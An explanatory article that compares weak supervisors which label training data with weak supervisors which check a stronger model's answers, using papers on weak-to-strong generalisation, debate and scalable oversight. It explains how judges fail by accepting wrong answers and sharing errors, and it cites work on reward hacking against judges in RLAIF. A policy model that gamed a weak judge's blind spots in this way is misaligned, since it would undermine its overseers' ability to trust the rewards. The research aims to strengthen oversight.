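# Weak supervisors that label versus weak supervisors that check a stronger model's answers

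## What are the two jobs a weak supervisor can be given?

Weak-to-strong supervision trains an AI model on a signal from a less capable model or person. The less capable party is called the weak supervisor, and the model being trained is called the strong model, the student or the policy. Machine learning normally uses labels from people who know the answers better than the model does. Researchers are interested in the weak-to-strong case because they expect some AI systems to become better at their tasks than the people who train them.

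Experiments give the weak supervisor one of two jobs. A labeller solves the training problems itself, and its answers become the targets that the strong model learns to reproduce. A checker hands over no solution. It accepts, scores or ranks candidate answers that the strong model has proposed. (Papers call a checker a verifier, a judge or an evaluator.)

### One maths problem, run twice

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) gives an example of a small language model getting a math problem wrong. In the problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many, so John has 25. The model skipped the word "twice" and answered 10 + 5 = 15.

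To test labelling, Yang and colleagues split a set of maths problems in half. They trained the small model on one half, with correct solutions, so that it had some skill to pass on. The small model then wrote its reasoning and an answer for every question in the other half. In the simplest version of the experiment, they trained a much larger model, Llama2-70b, on everything the small model had written, including the wrong answer of 15. Nobody corrected it, because the experiment imitates a world in which nobody has the answer key.

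The training step here, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the strong model's weights to make each token (word or word fragment) of the target text more probable, given the question and the preceding part of the target. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log p(next token | question, target so far). This sum doesn't depend on whether the target is right, so training pushes the model towards "15" exactly as it would push it towards "25". *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) uses the same method with longer targets. A weak model that has already learned to reason step by step writes out its full chain of thought, and the stronger student trains on all of it.

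In checking, the strong model first answers the question several times, with random sampling so that the attempts differ. For the roommates problem, Yang and colleagues print two attempts by their partly trained strong model, one using plain arithmetic and one using algebra, and both arrive at 25. Suppose a third attempt arrives at 15. The weak model then receives the question and one attempt at a time, with a prompt such as this one from Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026): "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." With the line "twice as many as Bob is 20" in its input, the weak model may take account of the word it missed. Or it may redo its own sum, get 15 again, reject both correct attempts and accept the wrong one.

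An example from Wang's experiment shows how a judge can miss an error. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model in training correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1. The judge was the larger of the two models, so it did not miss the error because it was the weaker model.

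### From verdicts to a better model

Labels have one obvious use. Verdicts have several, and they differ in how much they change the strong model.

In best-of-n selection, the strong model produces n candidates, the checker scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is a way of sampling from a model and leaves its weights unchanged. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) takes a similar approach, using several weak verifiers that each give a yes or no to every sampled response and a statistical model that estimates how far to trust each verifier. A variant is weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) tests both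 methods, including with a 7-billion-parameter checker that re-ranks the output of a 34-billion-parameter generator.

If the selected answers go back into training, the method becomes rejection sampling. The strong model writes a batch of candidates for each question (10 to 30 or more in the successful cases Lambert describes), the checker filters them, and supervised fine-tuning trains the strong model on the answers that remain. The loss function is the same as in the labelling pipeline, but the strong model learns from text it wrote itself.

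Preference optimisation needs pairs in which the checker has marked one answer as better. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The best-known version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works without first training a separate model to predict the scores. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, but the rejected answer's falls further.

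In reinforcement learning from a judge's score, the strong model writes answers, the judge scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes new answers, and the process repeats. In Wang's version, the model makes eight attempts at each problem, and the update depends on how each attempt's score compares with the average of the eight. If the judge gives all eight the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem, however many were right.

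A recent experiment at Google DeepMind used a weaker model to check a stronger one's answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class (the policy) on competition-style maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, its weights fixed, as the judge. The judge reads the question and the visible solution but not the policy's private reasoning. It votes eight times, and the share of favourable votes is the reward, so six out of eight gives 0.75. When the judge had to solve the problems itself, it got about 66% right. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so for most of training the judge was marking the work of a better solver than itself.

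### Why a small model stands in for a person

Researchers care about the case where a person supervises an AI system that is better at the task than the person is. This is hard to test today. For many tasks, no such system exists yet. Where one does, checking whether the supervision worked requires a source of correct answers that the supervisor didn't have.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model on a task beyond their own knowledge, and experts then review the result. These experiments take two groups of people and a lot of patience. Replacing the non-experts with a small model makes the experiment cheap and repeatable. The experimenters can withhold the answer key until the end, and they can vary the gap in ability between supervisor and student, which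 is hard to do with people.

The small model is meant as a temporary substitute for human supervisors. Jan Leike, who worked on the first large study of this kind, wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that the eventual aim is human supervision. But Kenton and colleagues think the arrangement could also be realistic as it is, since a developer might well use last year's model to judge next year's during training.

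Using weak models in place of human supervisors may make results look better than they would with humans. The study that Leike worked on gives two reasons. A future model will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may easily imitate human mistakes, whereas today's strong models have had little practice at predicting the mistakes of small ones. Their pretraining text also shows humans performing many of the test tasks well, which may make those skills easier to bring out than truly superhuman ones. For checkers, Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and policy have similar architectures and training data, so a human judge of a superhuman system could fail in ways that their experiment would never show.

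### The three-step design and the performance gap recovered

That study is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023). Its design, still the template for labelling experiments, has three steps.

1. Create the weak supervisor by fine-tuning a small model on correct answers. Then let it predict answers for a fresh set of examples. These predictions are the weak labels.
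2. Fine-tune a strong model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the same strong model on correct answers for comparison. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the strong model could do with perfect labels.

Burns and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. The models had to solve chess puzzles, predict which chatbot reply people prefer, and complete 22 language benchmarks converted to two-way classification. The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely by task.

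To compare such margins they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In their design, the floor is the weak supervisor's own score. If the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling model gets 80%, a student at 70% has recovered half of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5. At 60% its PGR would be 0, and at 80% it would be 1. PGR can also fall outside that range. A student at 58% has a PGR of −0.1, and Yang and colleagues report students that beat their ceiling on the harder competition problems, which puts their PGR above 1.

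Researchers still use this design with newer models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters label chat replies for one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents on the same problem reached 0.97 within five days. Such high scores may not carry over to other set-ups. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' better ideas to a production-scale model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

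Checking experiments also measure the share of the gap recovered, but which floor they should use is open to dispute. Kenton and colleagues report that 45% of the gap was recovered when a critic argued against each solution before the judge voted. Accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 77.3% with training on the true answers. The floor was 72.6%, which is the best accuracy from training against the same judge without a critic, not the judge's own score.

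### Choices that fix a design

New names for these methods appear quickly, and the same name can cover quite different experiments. Readers can usually tell the experiments apart by asking who writes the answer, what the weak supervisor outputs, and where the candidate answers come from.

Labelling and checking differ in who writes the answers, and most designs are clearly one or the other. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a mixed case. The strong model writes the text, as it would for a checker, but the weak side never gives a verdict on it. The training signal comes from comparing a small model before and after its own reinforcement learning. Training then pushes the strong model towards continuations that became more probable for the small model.

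The supervisor's output determines how much the strong model can learn from one example. A full solution specifies every token. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a "no" doesn't reveal the right answer. A ranking shows which of two answers is better, but not whether either is correct. Kenton and colleagues got worse results when their judge saw two solutions side by side than when it saw one at a time, because its preferences depended on things other than correctness. The remaining option is a comment. In the debate experiments, the strong model writes the comments as critiques meant to help the weak checker reach a better verdict, so they are more an input to the supervisor's signal than a signal of their own.

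The answers a checker judges can be fixed in advance or come from a model that is still being trained. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) has a weak model state preferences over stored pairs of replies, then trains a stronger model on those preferences to predict the quality of replies. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models mark stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems and measured the marks' accuracy, without training any model. In both cases the checker's mistakes stay the same because the answers don't change in response to them. In reinforcement learning, each update shifts the strong model towards the answers the checker accepted, so a checker that did well on early answers can end up judging very different ones. A labeller's mistakes, by contrast, are usually all in the dataset before the student's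 training begins.

### Producing an answer and recognising one

A labeller has to come up with the answer. When it can't, the strong model gets a wrong target or none. A checker can be useful even if it is a poor solver, provided it can tell the good answers of the particular model it checks from the bad ones. In one of the pairings that Elasky and colleagues used, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved 62.5% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%. If Flash labelled these puzzles, it would supply a correct target for one in eight. If it checked Pro's answers instead, most of them would already be right, and its usefulness would depend on how well it separated those from the wrong ones.

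However, a checker can only act on answers the strong model already produces. Suppose the strong model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts. With eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. In the other 66% of cases, even a flawless checker can only reject all eight answers, whereas a labeller that knew the correct answer could supply it.

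Checking is still attractive because of the hope that it is easier than solving. Ansh Radhakrishnan, in a post on the Alignment Forum, gives this as one of the hopes behind methods that use a strong model's own arguments to help its overseer. Leike reports some evidence for it from the workers who supplied data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. He says they were better at evaluating answers than at writing them, by a margin equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times more pretraining compute.

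I wouldn't expect that margin to hold for every task. In Kenton and colleagues' maths experiments, the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a flawed argument can still end in the right number. A judge that finds a flaw may therefore have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer is correct.

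## When do labelling and checking come to the same thing?

A judge that has to solve the problem before judging an answer does most of what a labeller does. If the question has only two possible answers, the judge does everything a labeller does, because accepting or rejecting one answer also determines the label.

Labelling and checking come to the same thing when a question has only two possible answers. Suppose the strong model answers "yes" when asked whether 391 is a prime number. A checker that accepts this is also answering "yes", and one that rejects it is answering "no", so the verdict determines the label and vice versa. A supervisor that labels 70% of such questions correctly will therefore also be right about 70% of the answers it checks, whoever proposed them. With four options, a rejection doesn't determine the label, because three options remain. On an open-ended maths problem,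 a rejection rules out only one of many possible answers.

All this assumes that the supervisor would give the same answer whether it is labelling or checking, but seeing the strong model's answer might change its own. Suppose the question is whether 391 is prime, and the strong model writes "no, because 391 = 17 × 23". A supervisor that would have guessed "yes" can multiply the two numbers and correct itself, whereas a labeller never sees the factorisation. If the strong model writes only "no", the supervisor has no reasoning to check. It might still defer to the strong model, but then its verdict only repeats that model's answer.

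### What experiments on two-answer questions can measure

Researchers often use two-answer questions. Burns and colleagues' language benchmarks all took this form, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses two-way versions of three of them. If the weak models in such an experiment had checked bare answers instead of labelling the questions, the students could have received exactly the same training signal. A good result therefore supports checking as much as labelling, and can't help anyone choose between them.

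The only possible remaining difference is how rejected answers are used. On a two-answer question, a rejected "yes" could go into the training data as a "no", but rejection sampling discards it.

Two-answer questions are better for measuring how an argument affects a supervisor. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) cut multiple-choice questions from nine tasks down to the correct answer and one random wrong answer. In one condition the judge chose between the two without help, which makes it a labeller. In others it chose after a stronger model had argued for one answer (consultancy), or after two copies of the stronger model had argued for opposite answers (debate). The questions and options were the same throughout, so any difference in accuracy must come from the arguments.

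Debate helped on reading-comprehension tasks where only the debaters could see the article, but it did no better than letting the judge read the article. On the other tasks, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing over answering alone. The arguments seem to have helped mainly by giving the judge facts it lacked. When the consultant could choose which answer to argue for, the judge found it equally convincing whether that answer was right or wrong.

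Arguments can also make a supervisor less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 started with high accuracy as a judge. Without special prompting, it lost some of that accuracy under both consultancy and debate, changing more judgements from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The problem is to find the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes at random get an even sum. The correct answer is 26/36, or 13/18. When Qwen2.5-72B checked a muddled solution by a small Llama model, it found a contradiction, calculated 13/18 itself and rejected the solution. It then checked a tidy solution by GPT-4o, which had left out the case where both people pick 2 and got 25/36. Qwen repeated GPT-4o's reasoning as correct and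 accepted the answer. As a labeller, the same model might well have got this problem right.

An experiment that compares labelling with checking needs questions with many possible answers, and candidate answers that come with reasoning. It also helps to report separately how well the supervisor solves questions and how well it judges answers. Elasky and colleagues list each judge's solo solve rate beside the quality of its verdicts. They score the verdicts with a measure that counts "correct" and "incorrect" equally, because otherwise a judge that approved everything would look accurate whenever most answers were right.

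### Checkers that solve the problem again

Even when a question has many possible answers, checking amounts to labelling if the checker ignores the reasoning and compares the final answer with its own. Some designs work this way. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that models were poor at grading maths, and proposed having the judge first answer the question independently, then showing it that answer as a reference while it grades.

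Zhou and colleagues found that checkers also tend to solve the problem themselves for comparison without being told to, and that their solutions are more often wrong on harder problems. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up the same. A 3-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer, 1/3. GPT-4o, the checker, calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind, so re-solving accounts for only some of these rejections.

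What is such a checker worth? Suppose that a strong model gets 60% of problems right and a weak one 50%, and that whether one is right has no bearing on whether the other is. The weak model solves each problem and accepts the strong model's answer only if it matches its own. When both are wrong, their answers coincide 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 problems:

- Both models are right on 300, and the checker accepts all of these.
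- The strong model alone is right on 300, and the checker rejects them.
- The weak model alone is right on 200, and the checker rejects the strong model's wrong answers.
- Both are wrong on 200. Their answers match on 20 of them, and the checker accepts those.

The checker accepts 320 answers, or 32%, and 300 of those are right, or about 94%. That is a big improvement on 60%, from a supervisor that gets half the problems wrong. In general, if the strong model is right with probability p, the weak one with probability q, and wrong answers coincide with probability c, then

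share of accepted answers that are right = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)c).

Now suppose there are only two possible answers. Two wrong answers are then always the same, so c is 1 and the checker accepts all 200 answers where both models are wrong. Of the 500 answers it accepts, 300 (60%) are right, the same percentage as with no checker.

A weak model that gets half of all two-answer questions right is only guessing. If it were right 70% of the time, about 78% of the accepted answers would be right. Under the formula, checking gives a gain only if q exceeds (1 − q)c. With two possible answers, this means the weak model must be right more than half the time. When there are many possible answers and wrong answers rarely coincide, a weak model that solves one problem in five can still be a useful filter.

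Every answer this checker accepts is one it would have given as a label, so re-solving is labelling with an agreement filter. The strong model trains on the weak model's labels, minus those it disagreed with, and the improvement comes from this filtering. In the example, plain labelling would supply 1,000 labels with 500 right, and the filter cuts this to 320 with 300 right. The filter discards 200 correct labels for problems that the strong model got wrong. The checker also rejects 300 correct answers from the strong model because the weak model couldn't find them itself.

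Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* when they used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. It overrated less accurate models, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

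### How often wrong answers coincide

The filter works only when the two models make different mistakes, so the result depends heavily on the 10% figure. Kim and colleagues measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using two collections of multiple-choice questions. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard whose questions have three wrong options each, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

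With these rates in place of the assumed 10%, and everything else in the example unchanged, the gain shrinks quickly.

| How often two wrong answers coincide | Share of candidates accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (assumed above) | 32% | 94% |
| 42% (HuggingFace leaderboard) | 38% | 78% |
| 60% (HELM) | 42% | 71% |
| 87% (Colombian law) | 47% | 63% |
| 100% (two possible answers) | 50% | 60% |

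Multiple-choice questions probably make things look worse than they would be for open-ended ones, because there are few wrong options and some of them are there to tempt people. Pairs of models also differ a lot. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong and counts how often both give the same wrong answer. For four pairs on a set of graduate-level science questions, the rate ranged from 0.465 down to 0.021. In the worked example it is 20 out of 700, or about 0.03, so pairs that share as few errors as the example assumes may well exist. (The measure also depends on how often each model is wrong, so the comparison is rough.)

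The table still assumes that the models fail on unrelated sets of questions, but hard questions tend to be hard for both. At the extreme, the weak model would miss all 400 problems that the strong model misses, plus 100 more. This hardly matters with a 10% coincidence rate, where 93% of accepted answers are still right, but at a 60% rate only 68% are. With two possible answers, the checker accepts 900 candidates, of which 500 (56%) are right, so using it is worse than accepting everything.

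Adding more supervisors of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but voting provides no way to tell which one.

Shared errors also seem to hurt checkers that read the reasoning. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that the more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. They define a checker's gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. This gain is 34 points in the 10% case above and zero in the two-answer case. For checkers from a different model family, the gain fell as the resemblance grew. On this evidence, a weak supervisor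 from the same family as the strong model is a poor choice for a checker, though it is convenient for experimenters.

### Designs that are hard to classify

Some experiments are hard to classify as labelling or checking because the supervisor's output looks like one while its work resembles the other. It helps to ask both who wrote the candidate answer and whether the supervisor had to solve anything.

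| Design | Who wrote the candidate? | Did the supervisor have to solve anything? | Which job is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues: two-way language tasks | The dataset's authors | Yes, in effect, as there was no reasoning to check | Either |
| Burns and colleagues: chess puzzles | Nobody | Yes, it had to find the move | Labelling |
| Burns and colleagues: preference prediction | An assistant model | No, it compared two replies | Checking, with the verdicts used as labels |
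| Weak model ranks two stored replies | Neither model in the experiment | No | Checking of fixed candidates |
| Grader with a reference answer | The model under test | No, but whoever supplied the reference did | Depends on the source of the reference |
| Step-by-step checker | The strong model | Single steps at most, if it follows instructions | Checking |

The best-known labelling experiment consists largely of verdicts on answers, because of how it set up its language tasks. Burns and colleagues paired each multiple-choice question with its candidate answers, one at a time. The target was 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The weak model gave a probability that each answer was correct, and the student learned to predict that probability. This is formally checking, but the candidates didn't come from the strong model and had no reasoning attached, so the weak model had to know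 the answer just as a labeller would. The student never learned to write answers, because the experimenters had replaced its output layer with one that could only choose between 0 and 1.

The chess puzzles are a clear case of labelling. The weak model read the moves that led up to a position and wrote down its preferred next move, which became the student's target. A position usually has dozens of legal moves, so marking one of them "wrong" would have left most of the problem unsolved. Chess is the only one of the three families where giving an answer and judging one clearly take different amounts of work.

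In preference prediction, the weak model compared two replies and wrote none of its own, so it acted as a checker. Its judgements then served as labels for a student learning to compare replies. Students recovered less of the gap between weak and strong performance on this task than on the others. Burns and colleagues left out the later step of using such a student to train a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how the weak model's judgements would affect a model that writes answers.

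In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) train a small model that can write replies, but they use it only to rank them. The model, which has 125 million parameters, first learns from human preferences. It then ranks pairs of stored replies, scoring each by how much more probable the preference training has made it. Larger models trained on these rankings achieve results close to those from human preferences. Ranking is a form of checking, but the larger model first learns to reproduce the preferred replies word for word. At that stage those replies serve as labels, though the small model didn't write them. Because the strong model didn't write them either, the experiment can't show whether the small model could tell the strong model's good answers from its bad ones.

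In principle, a grader with a reference answer only needs to check whether two answers match. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones and asking 13 models to grade strictly by the reference they were given. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2% when the new reference was a random answer of the same type, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop nearly disappeared when the new reference was the judge's own answer, which suggests that the judges could follow the instructions but tended to grade by their own answer when it conflicted with the reference. So a grader may act partly as a labeller even when it doesn't need to solve the problem.

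Whether such a grader provides weak supervision depends on where its reference comes from. If the reference is the true answer, the supervision isn't weak. If the weak model wrote it, the grader is the same as the re-solving checker. The strong model can also supply the reference itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each maths problem, took the most common one as the reference and rewarded every answer that matched it. The model therefore made its own labels, and it earned the same reward for matching a mistaken consensus as for matching a correct one.

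The step-by-step checker differs most from a labeller, because it can reject a solution for a bad step without knowing the right answer. *AgentV-RL* (2026) includes a grading prompt for this kind of inspection, with an instruction not to re-solve the problem unless a single local derivation is trivially needed. (The prompt also mentions an "Expected Answer", so it may mix two designs.) In the problem about the primes, GPT-4o's mistake was a single line claiming that both numbers must be odd for the sum to be even. A checker can refute that claim by noticing that 2 + 2 is even, without calculating a probability.

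How much work checking saves depends on the task. Lu and colleagues point out that a completed Sudoku is far quicker to check than to fill in, but that checking a matrix product has no such shortcut. They found larger gains from checking on logic and maths problems than on questions of fact, where the checker needs essentially the same knowledge as the solver. For example, if the question is which enzyme breaks down a certain sugar, the reasoning given may be little more than the name of an enzyme, so a checker that doesn't know the answer has no steps to inspect.

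## What does it mean for a supervisor to be weak at each job?

A supervisor is weak at labelling when its own answers are wrong, and weak at checking when it can't tell which of the stronger model's answers are right. The same small model can be bad at one job and passable at the other, so a statement like "the supervisor is 60% accurate" means little unless it specifies the job.

### When a labeller's accuracy misleads

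The usual measure of a labeller is label accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. Anyone with an answer key can calculate it without knowing which student will train on the labels. But students copy some mistakes more readily than others, so two equally accurate labellers can produce very different students.

Suppose house prices rise in a straight line with floor area, and the student can only learn straight lines. One labeller prices every house £10,000 too high. Another is off by £20,000 on every house, too high on a random half and too low on the rest. The second labeller is less accurate on every house, but with enough labels its errors cancel out and its student learns the true line. The first labeller's student still prices every house £10,000 too high.

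Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this. They measure error by its average square, and they assume that every labeller teaches the same student, whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels. In the simplest case, the student can represent some patterns and not others, and training finds the closest pattern it can represent. The labeller's error then splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't:

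labeller's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = representable part + floor

The student learns all of the labeller's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. It beats the labeller whenever the error it filters out is larger than the error it would make even with perfect labels.

In Li and Cai's smallest example, the labellers' average squared error is 5 in each of two imagined worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A minimum student error of 2 and a labeller's error made up of two parts, 4 and 1, would produce these numbers. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6, higher than its labeller's, if it can represent only the larger part.

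This matters when a developer has several labellers to choose from. A method that weights each labeller by its accuracy may give almost no weight to one whose errors are large but impossible for the student to copy, even though that is the one the student should rely on. Li and Cai also simulated labellers and found that the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did.

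No amount of unlabelled data can show which labeller is better for the student. Li and Cai construct a labeller that gives identical answers in two worlds that differ only in which answers are correct. In the first world, the labeller's squared error is 3.25 and its student's is 4.25. In the second, the labeller's is 11.25 and its student's is 8.25. Training a student on this labeller therefore increases the error in the first world, even though the labeller is more accurate there, and reduces it in the second. Telling the two worlds apart requires some correct answers, though perhaps not many. The number needed to choose a labeller well depends on how many labellers there are and how noisy the correct answers are, not on how complex the student is.

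The theory doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning, where a language model responds to its labels in more complicated ways, and all the experiments use synthetic data. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is a poor guide to value in practice. It still seems worth asking what kind of mistakes a labeller makes. A small model that skips the word "twice" in every maths problem makes a consistent mistake that a student model can learn. One that occasionally skips a random word may have the same label accuracy, but its mistakes are harder to copy.

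### Why a checker needs two numbers

Accuracy is a worse measure of a checker than of a labeler. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of its problems right. A checker that accepts every answer is right 90% of the time, but it is useless. Another checker accepts 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. It is right only 80% of the time, but 97% of the answers it accepts are correct.

Two percentages describe this better checker: its true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepts. Their difference, TPR − FPR, is Youden's J, which also matters for training on verdicts. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, such as one that accepts everything. Many papers instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of wrong answers rejected, which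 gives the same information because it equals (1 + J)/2.

Two checkers with the same J can behave differently. A lenient checker with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.45 has a J of 0.5, and so does a strict one with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.05. If the strong model gets half its problems right, the lenient checker accepts 70% of its answers, and 68% of those are correct. The strict checker accepts 30%, and 92% of those are correct. The strict one looks better for picking out a few solutions to train on. But it rejects almost half of the correct answers, which may include the only correct one on a problem the strong model rarely solves.

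What decides how clean the accepted answers are is the ratio of the two rates. If the odds that an answer is right are 1 to 1 before checking, they are TPR to FPR afterwards. In general,

odds after acceptance = odds before × (TPR / FPR).

A checker's TPR and FPR depend on whose answers it is checking and on which problems, whereas label accuracy can be measured before anyone has picked a student.

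### Harder problems and stronger models

Zhou and colleagues measured how much the two rates vary. They used 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open ones with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and had each one solve problems and check the answers of all 15. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered maths (2,347 problems), general knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in everyday language (901). Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers used the average success rate to measure difficulty. The checkers then read eight of each model's answers to a problem, four right and four wrong if the model had produced enough of each.

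Harder problems mainly lowered the checkers' true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers they accepted. When checkers rejected a correct answer, they had often gotten the problem wrong themselves. The share of wrong answers they caught showed no steady trend as difficulty increased.

The strength of the model that wrote the answers mainly affected the FPR. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Its J on Qwen3-32B's answers could therefore be no higher than 0.17, even if it accepted every correct one. If both models got 60% of their answers right, keeping only the answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepted could raise that share to at most 82% for Llama-3.1-8B and 64% for Qwen3-32B.

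Zhou and colleagues compared the models on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once, so the difficulty of the problems strong models fail on is unlikely to explain why their errors were harder to catch. Blind spots shared by a Qwen checker and a Qwen solver could well explain part of the drop in this pairing, but nearly every checker showed the same pattern, across all three kinds of problem. The pattern also held for reasoning models, which write long deliberations before answering.

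The most likely reason is that weak models make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves or getting simple steps wrong. Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for these surface errors, and it found fewer in stronger models' work. When a strong model goes wrong, it is more likely to have missed a case early on and then reasoned correctly from that mistake.

The checker rejects more right answers and accepts more wrong ones when strong models work on hard problems. This is a problem for weak supervision because those are the cases where people most want to use it.

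Better solvers were usually better checkers, and across all problems the relationship was close to linear, but it varied with difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, the correlation was above 0.9. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 (a J of 0.3) however good the checker was at solving. On easy problems, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the checker's solving rate up to about 90%, and steeply beyond that. On hard everyday-reasoning problems, checkers did worse than chance, and better solvers had no advantage.

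A stronger checker doesn't always solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as checkers of strong models' maths, neither raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 percentage points. GPT-4o was far more useful for checking weaker models' answers. On fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered their answers and by 2.5 points afterwards.

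### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a single number for a pairing of a generator, which writes the answers, and a checker. They call it the generation-verification gap, and it measures how much filtering helps:

gap = average score of the answers after filtering − average score before

The definition also allows for checkers that give grades, in which case better-graded answers count for more. If answers are simply right or wrong and the checker says yes or no, a little algebra turns the gap on a given problem into

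gap = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / (share of answers accepted),

where p is the chance that the generator gets the problem right. For the checker that re-solves every problem (p = 0.6, TPR = 0.5, FPR = 0.05, 32% accepted), this gives the same 34 points as before.

The gap has the same sign as Youden's J, so a checker helps only if it accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The gap also shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because filtering can't improve a set of answers that are all wrong or all right. To allow for this, Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible.

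The formula doesn't include the checker's own success at solving problems, which matters only through its effect on the TPR and FPR. The name "generation-verification gap" can therefore mislead, because it sounds like the difference between how well a model checks and how well it solves, and some researchers use it that way.

Song and colleagues mostly had models check their own answers, but in one experiment they paired different models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, using pretraining compute as the measure of ability. The gap grew as the checker became more capable and shrank as the generator did, with the other model held fixed in each case. They considered using a small model to check a larger one because it would take less compute, but found that a positive gap "cannot always be assured".

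Very small models had trouble checking even their own answers. Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B could solve some of the maths problems, but with nearly every method of checking, filtering their own answers brought no improvement or made the results worse. These models are old now, and their exact sizes matter less than the direction of the results. Zhou and colleagues, using different models and a different measure, also found that a checker becomes less useful as the model it checks improves.

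### Is checking easier than solving?

The main argument for giving weak supervisors the checker's job goes like this:

1. For many tasks, judging an answer takes less skill than producing one.
2. A weak model may therefore be able to judge a strong model's answers even if it couldn't have produced them.
3. Training on fairly good verdicts improves a strong model more than training on poor labels.
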